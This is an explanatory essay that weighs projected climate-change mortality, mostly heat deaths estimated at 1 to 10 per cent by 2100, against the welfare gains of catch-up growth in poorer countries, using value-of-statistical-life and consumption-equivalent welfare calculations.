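# Does economic catch-up by poorer countries offset the deaths caused by climate change?

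## The question and the quantities behind it

Climate change raises death rates, mainly through heat, and economic growth tends to lower them. Many of the hottest countries are also poor and have a lot of room to grow, so both effects will occur there for the rest of this century. Which effect matters more for the people alive in 2100 depends on whom we compare them with, so the question is partly one of moral philosophy as well as economics and public health.

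One hopeful answer is that people at the end of the century will be better off than people today, even in a hotter world and even if nobody invents anything in the meantime. Warming might raise the world's death rate by a few per cent by 2100. Over the same decades, poorer countries could adopt methods that richer countries already use, which alone could double or triple the average income. The extra deaths would be a real loss, but the higher income would pay for better food, housing, hospitals and cooling.

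Several writers expect living standards to keep rising despite climate change. Halstead, in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a report on what warming means for the distant future, expects income per person to rise by several hundred per cent by 2100, even after accounting for climate damage. Lomborg (2020), a critic of costly climate policy, expects a similar rise and a steep fall in global inequality. The philosopher Boudry, in *Today Is the Best Time To Be Born, Despite Climate Change*, argues that poverty and child mortality will keep falling, though somewhat more slowly than in a stable climate.

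All three allow for continued invention. Boudry's case relies heavily on human ingenuity, and the income figures in the other two come from projections in which technology keeps improving. The stricter version, which assumes no new inventions, is worth testing because if the conclusion still holds, it does not depend on forecasts of future discoveries.

Some critics think the estimated death toll is far too low. The founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion predicted the "slaughter, death, and starvation of 6 billion people this century", which Boudry quotes and rejects. Howard and Newman are more careful in *Forecasting Lives Lost to Climate Change*. According to the blogger Andrews, they give an enormous cumulative toll even for rapid decarbonisation, but offer their numbers as precautionary scenarios rather than predictions.

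Halstead, whose averages are optimistic, raises another objection. Many low- and middle-income countries have essentially never had a sustained rise in living standards, and Halstead thinks warming may leave a significant fraction of them worse off than they are today. Philosophers disagree about whether the wealth we leave to future generations can compensate them for the harm we cause. The chapter *Climate Change and Growth* disputes the view that we owe future generations a stable climate but not a growing economy, arguing that the benefits of growth are enormous compared with the costs of warming.

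### Counting the deaths

The crude death rate is the number of deaths in a year divided by the number of people alive, usually expressed per 100,000 people. The worldwide rate is about 750 to 800, or some 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people. If warming raises the death rate by 4 per cent, 832 people in every 100,000 die in a year when 800 would have died otherwise. Published estimates of the increase at the end of the century range from about 1 to 10 per cent, which at today's death rate is between 8 and 80 additional deaths per 100,000 people each year. In a population of eight billion, the low figure is more than 600,000 additional deaths a year.

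The rate is called "crude" because it ignores age. Japan has a much higher crude death rate than Bangladesh because a larger share of its people are old, even though life expectancy in Japan is about ten years longer. The world's population is ageing too, so its crude death rate could rise by 2100 even if health improved at every age. A fair comparison over time has to hold the mix of ages constant or use life expectancy instead.

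Excess deaths from warming are the deaths in a warmed world minus the deaths in the same world without the warming. This difference includes deaths from cold as well as heat, and cold currently kills more people. Boudry cites a 2021 study in *The Lancet* in which extreme cold accounted for nine times as many deaths as extreme heat, with the highest rate of cold deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Boudry attributes that high rate to poverty, which leaves people exposed to temperatures that would do little harm in a rich country.

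The nine-to-one ratio of cold deaths to heat deaths describes today's climate, so it does not show that warming would save lives. The effect of warming depends on how much each kind of death changes as the temperature rises. Suppose a city loses 90 people a year to cold and 10 to heat. If warming cuts cold deaths to 80 and raises heat deaths to 35, 15 more people die each year, even though cold still kills more than twice as many people as heat.

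The estimates of 1 to 10 per cent cover deaths caused by temperature itself. They mostly exclude deaths from famine, flood and war, which is one reason Howard and Newman arrive at such different numbers.

### Catch-up and the frontier

Catch-up growth, or convergence, is growth in poorer countries that comes from adopting technology, capital and institutions that richer countries already have. A district that gets its first reliable electricity supply grows in this way. The technological frontier is the set of the most productive methods in use anywhere, so frontier growth requires inventing better ones.

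Nath, Ramey and Klenow build this distinction into an economic model. In it, countries jointly advance the technological frontier, new methods spread across borders, and each country's productivity depends partly on technology from abroad and partly on conditions at home. All countries grow at the same rate in the long run, but their income levels remain permanently different. The spread of technology can therefore keep a poor country growing without closing the gap. Full catch-up also requires conditions at home to improve.

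A frozen frontier is the assumption that no new technology appears but existing technology can still spread. An example with invented figures, not far from the real proportions, shows roughly how much average income could still grow. Suppose one billion people have an average income of $60,000 and seven billion an average of $12,000, which makes the world average $18,000. If the poorer seven billion reach $36,000 and the rich stay at $60,000, the world average rises to $39,000, a little more than double. If the poorer group catches up entirely, the world average reaches $60,000, more than triple its starting level and the most it can reach under this assumption.

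Ordinary forecasts are higher because they include growth from invention. Halstead reports expert surveys in which income per head rises by between 200 and 2,000 per cent by 2100. Dietz cites a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues with a median forecast of 2 per cent growth a year from 2010 to 2100, which would multiply income almost sixfold. A rise of 200 per cent is a tripling, so even near-complete catch-up without new inventions would be towards the bottom of what the experts expect.

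Halstead also separates frontier growth from catch-up growth because frontier growth has more scope to uncover dangerous new technologies. A world with only catch-up growth might therefore be poorer but somewhat safer.

### The scenarios

Researchers use standard scenarios because nobody can confidently forecast emissions and incomes in 2100. A Representative Concentration Pathway, or RCP, is a path of greenhouse gas concentrations. The number in its name is roughly the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the climate system takes up by 2100. RCP4.5 is a medium-low pathway that most likely leads to about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by the end of the century. RCP8.5 is a very high pathway that leads to about 4.4°C. Halstead considers RCP4.5 the most likely outcome of current policy.

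The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs, are five storylines for population, income and inequality to 2100. SSP1 describes greener growth, and SSP2 follows a middle course. SSP3 describes a fragmented world with a large population and slow growth, while SSP4 describes a deeply unequal one. In SSP5, growth is very fast and runs on fossil fuels. The standard income paths leave out damage from climate change, so researchers have to subtract it afterwards. Halstead points out that they also leave out nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

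A projection of deaths needs both an RCP, which sets the amount of warming, and an SSP, which sets how many people live where and how much they can spend on protecting themselves. Some pairings are inconsistent. RCP8.5 requires so much coal, oil and gas that, on Halstead's reading, only the fast-growing economy of SSP5 could produce it. Some studies nevertheless combine it with SSP3, whose economy grows too slowly to burn that much fuel.

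Halstead still considers the combination of SSP3 and RCP8.5 useful, because the same emissions could lead to different amounts of warming. With the emissions SSP3 would produce under current policy, there is about a 1 in 20 chance of warming of around 4.5°C or more. The combination can therefore represent a poor world that warms more than expected for its emissions.

When a calculation combines deaths and incomes, it matters a great deal that both come from the same scenario. A death toll estimated for a poor, slow-growing world should be compared with the incomes projected for that world, not with the much higher incomes of SSP5.

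### Better off than whom?

"Better off than today" compares future people with present people. "Better off than without warming" compares future people with the same future minus the warming. The first can be true while the second is false, as in this invented country of ten million people:

| | Today | 2100 with warming | 2100 without warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income (today = 100) | 100 | 285 | 300 |
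| Deaths per 100,000 a year, same mix of ages | 800 | 624 | 600 |

With warming, income almost triples and the death rate falls by more than a fifth, so on average people are much better off than today. But income is 5 per cent lower and the death rate 4 per cent higher than in the same year without warming. If the population is still ten million, the higher death rate means 2,400 extra deaths a year.

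Lomborg similarly projects that welfare per person will reach 450 per cent of today's level by 2100 without climate damage and 434 per cent with it, a loss of about 3.6 per cent. He mostly measures welfare by GDP per person, because it correlates with health, longer life, life satisfaction and much else. But warming can make income and health diverge by adding deaths while average incomes rise.

Readers can easily confuse losses relative to a future without warming with losses relative to today. Halstead warns that projections of lower crop yields make the first comparison, so harvests could be larger than today's despite a projected "fall". Boudry makes the same point about GDP, since the couple of percentage points that economists expect to lose at 3°C would come off a much larger future economy. The essay *What The Most Detailed Report Ever Compiled On Existential Risks From Climate*,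 a sympathetic summary of Halstead, makes both comparisons. It predicts that other declines in mortality will more than offset a 1 per cent rise in deaths, but still says that a million extra deaths a year would make it very important to limit warming.

The word "offset" is ambiguous in the same way. Both columns for 2100 include catch-up growth, so the difference between them is only the damage from climate change. Growth can still make that damage smaller, because richer people are better protected against heat. But the growth itself can outweigh the deaths only in a comparison with today.

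However, where growth depends on burning fossil fuels, it also causes warming, so the outcomes in the right-hand column may not be achievable. Boudry makes this argument on behalf of poor countries, against the Western governments and lenders that are cutting off money for fossil fuel projects there.

### What the claim has to assume

Four conditions must hold for people in 2100 to be better off than people today despite deaths from climate change and without new inventions.

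1. *The death toll is of the stated size.* Warming adds a few per cent to the death rate and not several times that, once one has counted the avoided cold deaths and whatever the temperature studies leave out.

2. *Catch-up happens.* Poorer countries take up existing technology widely enough to double or triple the world's average income. Lomborg expects inequality to fall to levels unknown even in the nineteenth century. Halstead, going by past growth rates, finds the unequal SSP4 the most plausible of the five storylines.

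3. *Warming does not stop it.* Here economists distinguish a level effect, which lowers income once by some percentage, from a growth effect, which lowers the growth rate so that the loss compounds. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is nearly five times its original size after eighty years. At 1.5 per cent it is only about 3.3 times its original size, which is a third less.

4. *Gains to some can be set against the deaths of others.* An average can rise while the people who die get nothing from the rise. A higher salary in Hanoi does nothing for someone who dies in a heatwave in Niamey, and anyone who calls the world better off on balance has to say why the one may count against the other, and at what rate.

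## Putting income and the risk of death on one scale

People trade money against small risks of death. Some take a dangerous job because it pays better, and others pay extra for a safer car. Economists use such choices to weigh changes in the risk of death against changes in income. One of their two standard methods, the value of a statistical life, converts deaths into money. The other, consumption-equivalent welfare, converts a shorter life into a percentage of consumption.

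### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $60 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $6 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $6 million. This figure only scales up what people would pay to avoid small risks, and hardly anyone would accept $6 million in exchange for certain death.

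In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) value the life of a 40-year-old American at $6 million in 2007 prices. They cite Viscusi and Aldy's survey of the research, which recommends a value between $5.5 million and $7.5 million.

Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), which reproduces United Nations data, gives a world death rate of 767 per 100,000 people for 2026. A 2 per cent rise would add about 15 deaths per 100,000. Average income in the United States was roughly $48,000 in 2007, so $6 million is about 125 years' income. If people everywhere valued their lives at 125 times their annual income, they would give up about 1.9 per cent of that income to avoid those 15 deaths.

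Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, use a value of a statistical life to convert the deaths they project under very high emissions (RCP8.5) into money. They add the estimated cost of protecting people from heat, for a total of about 3.2 per cent of world GDP in 2100.

A single value for every death ignores how many years each person had left to live. The $6 million figure is for a 40-year-old with about half a lifetime left, but many people who die in heatwaves are in their eighties. Carleton and colleagues therefore vary the value with age in their preferred estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The other method counts years of life instead of deaths.

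### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Jones and Klenow imagine someone who will live a whole life in one country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or die young. They ask, for example, what share of American consumption this person would need in the United States to be as well off as in France. In 2005 the French consumed 60 per cent as much per person as Americans, but they lived longer, worked less and had a more equal society. Including these differences raises French welfare to 92 per cent of the American level.

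In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the number of years lived by the utility, or wellbeing, of each year:

*U* = *e* × (*ū* + log *c*)

Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is consumption as a multiple of the American average in 2007, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant *ū* measures how good a year of life is at that American average. Jones and Klenow choose *ū* = 5.00 because it makes the remaining life of a 40-year-old American worth $6 million, so this method relies on the other one for its dollar value of life. Their full formula also adds a term for leisure and subtracts one for inequality.

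Write *u* for the utility of one year, *ū* + log *c*. A change in life expectancy and a change in consumption then combine as follows:

change in welfare = *u* × (proportional change in *e*) + (change in log *c*)

When *u* is 5, a life that is 1 per cent shorter is as bad as a 5 per cent cut in consumption. Shortening a life is worse than cutting consumption by the same percentage because someone who loses a year loses everything in it, while someone who has to spend less can give up the purchases that matter least.

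*u* is higher where people live better. When leisure and inequality are included, the figures in *Beyond GDP?* imply a *u* of about 4.7 for the United States, about 3 for someone at the world's average income in 2007, 1.8 for India in 2005 and about 0.5 for Malawi in 2004.

In an earlier study, *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005) used a similar utility function to examine whether poor countries had been catching up. They combined income and longevity into "full income" for 96 countries between 1960 and 2000. Full income grew by 4.1 per cent a year in the half of countries that were poorest in 1960, with health contributing 1.7 percentage points, and by 2.6 per cent in the richer half, with health contributing 0.4 points. The gap in income alone had not narrowed up to the 1990s. Jones and Klenow likewise find that longer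 lives added about one percentage point a year to welfare growth between the 1980s and the mid-2000s.

So the method can give longevity a lot of weight. If it counts the deaths from warming as a small loss, that is because they reduce average lifespan by much less than medicine and rising incomes have increased it.

### A 2 per cent rise, step by step

At today's population, a 2 per cent rise means about 1.3 million more deaths a year, on top of 63.6 million.

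The next step is to turn those deaths into life expectancy. Let *S*(*a*) be the chance of surviving to age *a*, so that life expectancy is the sum of *S*(*a*) over all ages. If the risk of death rises by a proportion *δ* at every age, *S* becomes *S* to the power 1 + *δ*. For a small *δ*, life expectancy then falls by

*δ* × *H* × *e*, where *H* = −(sum of *S* log *S*) / (sum of *S*)

Demographers call *H* the life-table entropy. Multiplying it by life expectancy gives the average number of years people had left to live when they died. For the world today, *H* is about 0.15 to 0.2 and life expectancy is 73.8 years, so the average person who dies loses 11 to 15 years. A 2 per cent rise in the risk of death shortens life expectancy by 2 per cent of that, or 0.22 to 0.30 years, roughly three months.

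As a quick check, an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so a person whose risk is 2 per cent higher than normal has the risk of someone about 0.23 years (a little under three months) older.

Three months is 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of a life of 73.8 years. With *u* between 3 and 5, the loss is worth 0.9 to 2 per cent of consumption. Doubling income adds log 2, or 0.69, to welfare if consumption also doubles. The extra deaths subtract 0.009 to 0.02 on the same scale, so the doubling changes welfare by about 35 to 75 times as much.

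The table repeats the calculation for a 10 per cent rise, the top of the range of published estimates.

| | 2 per cent rise | 10 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per 100,000 people a year | 15 | 77 |
| Extra deaths a year, 2026 population | 1.3 million | 6.4 million |
| Fall in life expectancy | about 3 months | 13 to 18 months |
| Equivalent cut in consumption | 0.9 to 2 per cent | 4 to 10 per cent |
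| Share of the gain from a doubling of income | 1 to 3 per cent | 6 to 14 per cent |

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates that world life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, a loss of about 20 months. A 10 per cent rise in death rates from warming would lower life expectancy by somewhat less, but the loss would last, whereas life expectancy recovered within a few years of the pandemic. A 2 per cent rise would undo about two years' worth of the gains that the United Nations projects between now and the 2050s.

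### The rise that would cancel a doubling

Suppose income doubles and death rates rise until people are no better off than before. Lifetime utility starts at *e* × *u*, where *e* is life expectancy and *u* is the utility of a year of life. Doubling income raises the utility of each year to *u* + 0.69, so lifetime utility is unchanged when life expectancy falls to *u* / (*u* + 0.69) of its old level.

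If *u* is 5, that is a fall of 12 per cent, or 9 years. If *u* is 3, it is a fall of 19 per cent, or 14 years, which would return world life expectancy to about 60.

Dividing these falls by *H* suggests that death rates would have to rise by 60 to 125 per cent. These figures are too low, because the formula with *H* is accurate only for small changes and exaggerates the years lost from large ones. Under the rule that risk doubles every eight years, a loss of 9 years takes a rise of nearly 120 per cent and a loss of 14 years takes more than 200 per cent. Death rates at every age would therefore have to roughly double, and even the lowest figure here, 60 per cent, is six times the highest published estimate.

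This result applies to an average person whose income and risk of death both rise. In a country where incomes stay flat, even a 1 per cent rise in the risk of death leaves people worse off, because no income gain offsets it.

### Why the crude death rate misleads

The crude death rate is not adjusted for age, so it can rise even as people live longer. According to Statistics Times, world life expectancy rose from 71.6 to 73.8 years between 2015 and 2026, while the crude death rate rose from 754 to 767 per 100,000 people. Global Issues' *The Worldwide Demographic Ageing Transformation* (2025) projects that the share of people aged 65 and over will grow from 10 per cent in 2025 to 16 per cent in 2050, and later to 24 per cent. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above, up from 17 per cent in 1995.

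In a population of constant size and age mix, annual deaths equal the population divided by life expectancy. Population Connection's *New United Nations Population Estimates and Projections* gives a projected life expectancy of 82.1 years for 2100. That implies roughly one death a year for every 82.1 people, or about 1,220 per 100,000. This would be about 60 per cent above today's rate, even though people would live eight years longer.

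The same toll is therefore a smaller percentage of deaths in 2100 than of deaths today. Fifteen extra deaths per 100,000 are 2 per cent of today's deaths but about 1.2 per cent of those in 2100. The 73 per 100,000 that Carleton and colleagues project for the end of the century would be 9.5 per cent of today's rate but 6 per cent of the later one. To convert a toll into life expectancy, one should divide it by the deaths expected in the same year. This places the 73 nearer the middle of the table above than its right-hand column.

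When a study gives a percentage, the correction goes in the opposite direction. If warming adds 2 per cent to deaths in 2100, that is 24 extra deaths per 100,000 people. The United Nations expects a population of 10.2 billion at the end of the century, so there would be about 2.5 million extra deaths a year, nearly twice as many as the same calculation gives for 2026.

The denominator also affects the estimate of 1.9 per cent of income, which is based on the value of a statistical life. This estimate is close to the one based on life expectancy partly by luck, because two errors push it in opposite directions. Pricing every death like that of a 40-year-old makes the cost too high. Using today's crude death rate makes it too low for a person followed through to old age, because that rate is low while the world's population is still fairly young.

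### The age of the people who die

The three-month figure is based on assuming that the risk rises by the same proportion at every age. Most of the extra deaths are then among old people, who are already the most likely to die, but some are among children and young adults.

Suppose instead that all the extra deaths occur among frail people with about five years left to live. Two more deaths for every hundred then shorten the average life by 0.02 × 5 years, or just over one month, a loss worth at most 0.7 per cent of consumption. If all the extra deaths were among newborn babies, each would lose about 74 years. The average life would be 18 months shorter, a loss worth 6 to 10 per cent of consumption. This loss is about fifteen times as large for the same number of deaths.

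Carleton and colleagues find that extreme heat and cold raise death rates most among people aged 65 and over, which points towards the smaller loss. Deaths from hunger or infectious disease fall more heavily on children, so they would mean a larger loss. A study that reports only the number of deaths omits age at death, which can affect average welfare more than whether death rates rise by 2 per cent or 10.

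### Whether a poor person's death counts for less

If people value their lives at 125 times their annual income, someone who earns $60,000 has a statistical life worth $7.5 million and someone who earns $3,000 has one worth $375,000. An analyst who simply adds up dollars will treat one death at the higher income as equal to twenty at the lower.

Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, shows how much depends on this. The social cost of carbon is the money value of all the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler finds that 83 per cent of the resulting deaths would occur in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and prices the same deaths in four ways.

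| How the calculation values lives and money | Cost per tonne, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lives in proportion to each country's income | $237 |
| Every life at the world average | $380 |
| Each loss by its effect on wellbeing, in dollars of an average American | $3,567 |
| The same, with extra weight for people who are worse off | $11,839 |

In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency used the method that gives the lowest figure. The highest figure is 50 times as large. By comparison, a well-known dispute between the economists Stern and Nordhaus over how to discount the future changes Bressler's result by a factor of four. Bressler does not argue for any of the methods.

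The large jump comes from weighting money by income. Under log utility, an extra dollar adds twenty times as much wellbeing for someone with an income of $3,000 as for someone with $60,000. With that weighting, the $375,000 for the poorer person and the $7.5 million for the richer one represent the same loss of wellbeing.

Consumption-equivalent welfare already makes this adjustment, because it compares the months of life a person loses with a percentage of that person's own consumption. But it still gives less weight to a year of life in a poorer country, because the utility of that year, *u*, is lower. If a year of life has a utility of 0.5 in Malawi and 4.7 in the United States, losing a year in Malawi lowers measured welfare very little. Jones and Klenow report that a life expectancy of 61 lowers welfare in South Africa by more than a life expectancy of 50 does in Malawi, simply because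 Malawians are poorer, a result they say "seems extreme". When they value the missing years at the American rate instead, the gap in welfare between the United States and Malawi widens from about 106 times to 796 times.

Few studies have measured the value of life in developing countries, as Jones and Klenow acknowledge, so there is little evidence to settle the matter. For readers who think a year of life is worth the same everywhere, the appropriate figure is the upper end of the range for consumption in the worked cases, which rests on a *u* of 5. On that basis, a 2 per cent rise in death rates is equivalent to losing about 2 per cent of consumption, and a 10 per cent rise to losing nearly 10 per cent.

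### What log utility assumes

With log utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. The value of each dollar of growth therefore depends heavily on who receives it.

In the previous section's invented example, seven billion people went from $12,000 to $36,000 while one billion stayed at $60,000. Average income slightly more than doubled, and average utility rose by 0.96, well above the 0.69 from doubling everyone's income. If all the growth had gone to the richest billion, their incomes would have needed to reach $204,000 to double the world average, and average utility would have risen by only 0.15. Catch-up growth therefore raises average utility by more than the change in average income suggests, while growth at the top raises it by much less. Even a gain of 0.15 is larger than the loss in utility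 from a 10 per cent rise in death rates.

Some economists think the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer than a logarithmic function implies. Jones and Klenow test two such functions. In the steeper one, leaving leisure aside, doubling consumption from 23 per cent of the American average is worth about twice as much as doubling it from the American average. This again favours growth among the poor. However, these functions imply that life in the poorest countries is worse than death, and Jones and Klenow had to add a constant to everyone's consumption to prevent this.

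The logarithm has the same problem at a lower level of consumption. With *ū* at 5, a year of life has negative utility for anyone who consumes less than about 0.7 per cent of the American average, so the formula counts a longer life for that person as a loss. No country in *Beyond GDP?* has average consumption that low, but some people within those countries may consume that little.

### Counting each loss once

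Warming can both lower incomes and raise death rates. An analyst who wants the total effect has to add the two, and can easily count something twice.

Double counting is most serious with estimates of total climate damage. Bressler notes that in the latest models, deaths make up 50 to 80 per cent of all damages when priced by the Environmental Protection Agency's method. Anyone who treats such a total as lost income and then subtracts the deaths as well counts most of the loss twice. Bressler avoids this by adding the deaths to separate estimates for farming, energy and sea-level rise.

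Air conditioning can cause a smaller overlap. The 3.2 per cent of GDP from Carleton and colleagues includes what people spend to protect themselves from heat, and an estimate of energy-sector damages may include the same electricity. The death toll from Carleton and colleagues already allows for richer people being better protected. It would be about three times as high without adaptation and income growth, so reducing it again because the future will be richer would count that protection twice.

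The formula can also count the benefits of growth twice. Jones and Klenow point out that consumption of health care, food and shelter affects how long people live. If a family spends extra income on medicine and lives longer as a result, the formula counts both the spending and the extra years as gains, although the family bought the medicine only to live longer. The safest procedure is to count deaths only in life expectancy and market losses only in consumption, and to exclude from consumption whatever people spend just to stay alive.

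## The estimate that warming raises the death rate by 1 to 4 per cent

The lower half of the published range comes largely from one study. Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Estimates of country level temperature-related mortality damage functions*, projected how heat and cold would change death rates in nearly every country. They compared 2080–2099 with 2001–2020 and found these increases in the world's death rate (95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets):

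| | RCP4.5 (2.2°C) | RCP8.5 (4.3°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the protection that rising incomes bring | 1.8% (0.8 to 2.8) | 6.2% (2.5 to 10.0) |
| With that protection | 1.1% (0.4 to 1.9) | 4.2% (1.8 to 6.7) |

The temperatures in the table are above pre-industrial levels, but the percentages cover only the effect of warming since 2001–2020. They exclude any deaths that earlier warming already causes, so they are suitable for a comparison with people today. Halstead calculates that the lower row implies about 1 million extra deaths a year by 2100 on RCP4.5 and 5 million on RCP8.5. If the risk of death rose by 4.2 per cent at every age, the loss would be worth about 2 to 4 per cent of consumption.

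### From 23 countries to the whole world

Temperature plays a part in 1 to 10 per cent of all deaths, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Human Deaths from Hot and Cold Temperatures and Implications for Climate Change*. Most of these deaths are from conditions such as heart or lung disease rather than from heatstroke or hypothermia alone, so researchers have to detect the effect of temperature by comparing the number of deaths on hot, mild and cold days.

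Gasparrini and colleagues did this in 2017 for 23 countries with about 40 per cent of the world's population. Their records covered 24 years in the United States but only 4 or 5 in Vietnam and the Philippines. For each country, they estimated how the temperature on a given day affects deaths over the following three weeks, which is long enough to include delayed deaths from cold and to correct for heatwaves that kill people who would have died within days anyway. Gasparrini and colleagues then applied these estimates to projected temperatures for the 2050s and 2090s under four emissions pathways, assuming that people would be no better protected than in the past.

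Bressler and colleagues did not analyse any death records themselves. They took the 368 projections from the earlier study, half for heat and half for cold, and looked for formulas that would reproduce them from each country's climate and income. This one worked best for heat:

heat = −0.532*T* − 0.0629*T*² + 0.525*TH* − 0.0409*TH* log *y*

*T* is the country's warming in °C since 2001–2020, *H* is the average temperature of its hottest month, and *y* is its income per person in dollars. The result is the percentage by which extra heat deaths raise the country's death rate. For cold, including income did not improve the predictions, so the formula uses only warming and the average temperature of the coldest month, *C*:

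cold = −1.441*T* + 0.199*T*² − 0.0113*TC*

This result is usually negative, because warming prevents deaths from cold. The next table adds the two effects for three invented countries that each warm by 2°C.

| | Hot and poor | Hot and rich | Cool and rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest and coldest months | 30°C, 20°C | 30°C, 20°C | 18°C, −2°C |
| Income per person | $4,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Effect of heat on the death rate | +9.8% | +3.9% | +1.8% |
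| Effect of cold on the death rate | −2.5% | −2.5% | −2.0% |
| Net effect | +7.3% | +1.4% | −0.2% |

The net effect is about five times as large in the hot, poor country as in the rich one with the same climate. The actual projections vary more. Under RCP8.5, if rising incomes gave no protection, the death rate would fall by 1.6 per cent in Iceland and rise by 25.5 per cent in Niger. Rising incomes reduce the increase in Niger to 16.7 per cent.

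The cold formula also helps explain why the harm accelerates as the world warms. The first degree of warming prevents the most cold deaths. Beyond about 4°C, further warming prevents hardly any, while heat deaths keep rising. Bressler and colleagues say that heat deaths themselves accelerate, but the *T*² term in their preferred heat formula is slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

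The extrapolation is weakest for Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, where Bressler and colleagues project the largest increases, because none of the 23 countries is in those regions. When they tested the formulas on projections they had held back, the cold formula explained about 62 per cent of the variation and the heat formula only 35 per cent. The heat formula also gave results far below the original projections for Thailand, Mexico and Vietnam under RCP8.5. These are among the hotter and poorer countries in the data, so the formula may underestimate deaths in similar countries. However, the original projections for all three were very uncertain.

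### Where the figure of 2 per cent comes from

People often quote a rise of "about 2 per cent" in the death rate. This is close to the 1.8 per cent that Bressler and colleagues estimate for RCP4.5 without rising incomes, but they do not give "about 2 per cent" as a main result.

With rising incomes, warming of 2.2°C raises the death rate by 1.1 per cent and warming of 4.3°C raises it by 4.2 per cent. A straight line between these points reaches 2 per cent at about 2.8°C, but the harm accelerates, so the true temperature is probably slightly higher. A rise of 2 per cent by the end of the century is therefore a reasonable reading of the study if the world warms by a little under 3°C.

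This is close to the 2.7°C that Halstead expects from current policy. Halstead pairs that temperature with a rise in the death rate of around 1 per cent, but Bressler and colleagues calculated that rise for 2.2°C. At 2.7°C, the straight line gives a rise of about 1.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure Halstead reports.

### Whether the estimate is too pessimistic

Halstead thinks the estimate is too high, for two reasons. The first is that Bressler and colleagues take future incomes from SSP3, a scenario with slow economic growth. Halstead finds its assumptions about Asia especially pessimistic.

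In a country whose hottest month averages 30°C, each doubling of income lowers the effect of heat on the death rate by about 0.85 percentage points per degree of warming. If the hot, poor country in the table caught up with the hot, rich one, 2°C of warming would raise its death rate by 1.4 per cent instead of 7.3 per cent, so catch-up growth would prevent most of the deaths that warming would otherwise cause there.

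However, the estimate of this benefit comes from comparing countries that differ in many ways besides income, and the income term just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The data are consistent with higher incomes protecting people from heat, but the size of that protection is very uncertain.

Halstead's second reason is that Bressler and colleagues may understate adaptation by up to a factor of five. The main form of adaptation they mention is air conditioning, which explains only about 15 to 20 per cent of the fall in heat deaths in several rich countries, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Rising incomes take 2 percentage points off the 6.2 per cent increase on RCP8.5. Halstead argues that if the full effect of adaptation is five times as large, it would cancel the increase.

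But the income term captures anything that makes heat less deadly in richer countries, which could include better housing, better hospitals and more indoor jobs as well as air conditioning. Bressler and colleagues mention air conditioning only as an example. Multiplying the income effect by five would count many of these other protections twice.

The result would also be implausibly large. At 3 to 4°C of further warming, the cold formula gives a roughly 3 per cent fall in the death rate, so heat must add about 9 per cent for the net rise to be 6.2 per cent. Five times the income effect is 10 percentage points, which is more than the effect of heat.

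Halstead is still right that the estimate omits some adaptation. A city can set up heat alerts without becoming richer, and people can learn to avoid working in the hottest part of the day. Bressler and colleagues say they leave out such changes, and they cite a review in which several studies found that people had become less sensitive to heat over time.

Carleton and colleagues estimate that adaptation to a hotter climate, separately from the effect of income, lowers the toll by 29 per cent, from 104 to 73 deaths per 100,000, although the cost of adapting is equivalent to another 11 deaths per 100,000. The same percentage reduction would lower the estimates by Bressler and colleagues from 4.2 to 3.0 per cent and from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent, which is a worthwhile correction but far smaller than a fivefold reduction.

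### Causes of death that temperature studies leave out

A study that counts deaths in the three weeks after a hot day will miss deaths from a famine caused by a failed harvest. It will also miss most deaths from a longer malaria season, or from a war that breaks out after years of drought.

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Bressler tried to include as many causes of death as possible. Bressler reviewed 100 studies and combined the results of three: the 2017 study by Gasparrini and colleagues, an early version of the study by Carleton and colleagues, and a 2014 report by the World Health Organization (WHO). The estimated rise in the death rate is 3.8 per cent at 4.1°C of warming. This amounts to 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100, with 4.6 million a year by the end of the century, about as many as obesity caused in 2017. If warming stops at 2.4°C, the total falls to 9 million.

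Bressler's 3.8 per cent is close to the 4.2 per cent from Bressler and colleagues, but the two figures are not independent, because both are based on the projections by Gasparrini and colleagues. The uncertainty is also wide enough that, in Bressler's low estimate, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide prevents more deaths than it causes.

Bressler included only deaths from heat and cold, because this made the source of the deaths clear and few suitable projections existed for other causes. In Health Policy Watch's *Climate change could become leading global risk factor for health*, Bressler says that including other causes would probably raise the total.

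The WHO report gives some idea of how much. Pottier, Fleurbaey and colleagues (2020), in *Climate change and population*, list its projections of the extra deaths from climate change in 2050:

| Cause | Extra deaths in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Heat, people over 65 | 94,621 |
| Undernutrition, children under 5 | 84,697 |
| Diarrhoeal disease, children under 15 | 32,955 |
| Malaria | 32,695 |
| Dengue | 282 |

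The four causes other than heat add up to about 151,000 deaths. Bressler and colleagues project 580,000 extra deaths from heat and cold in the same year under RCP4.5, so adding the other four causes would raise their total by about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the WHO used an older emissions scenario.

The omitted causes matter much more in years of life than in a count of deaths. Undernutrition and diarrhoeal disease account for about 118,000 of the deaths, all among children. If each child loses 65 to 70 years, together they lose about 8 million years of life. If the 580,000 people who die from heat and cold lose 11 to 15 years each, as the average person who dies today does, together they lose 6 to 9 million years. Including undernutrition and diarrhoeal disease could therefore roughly double the years of life lost.

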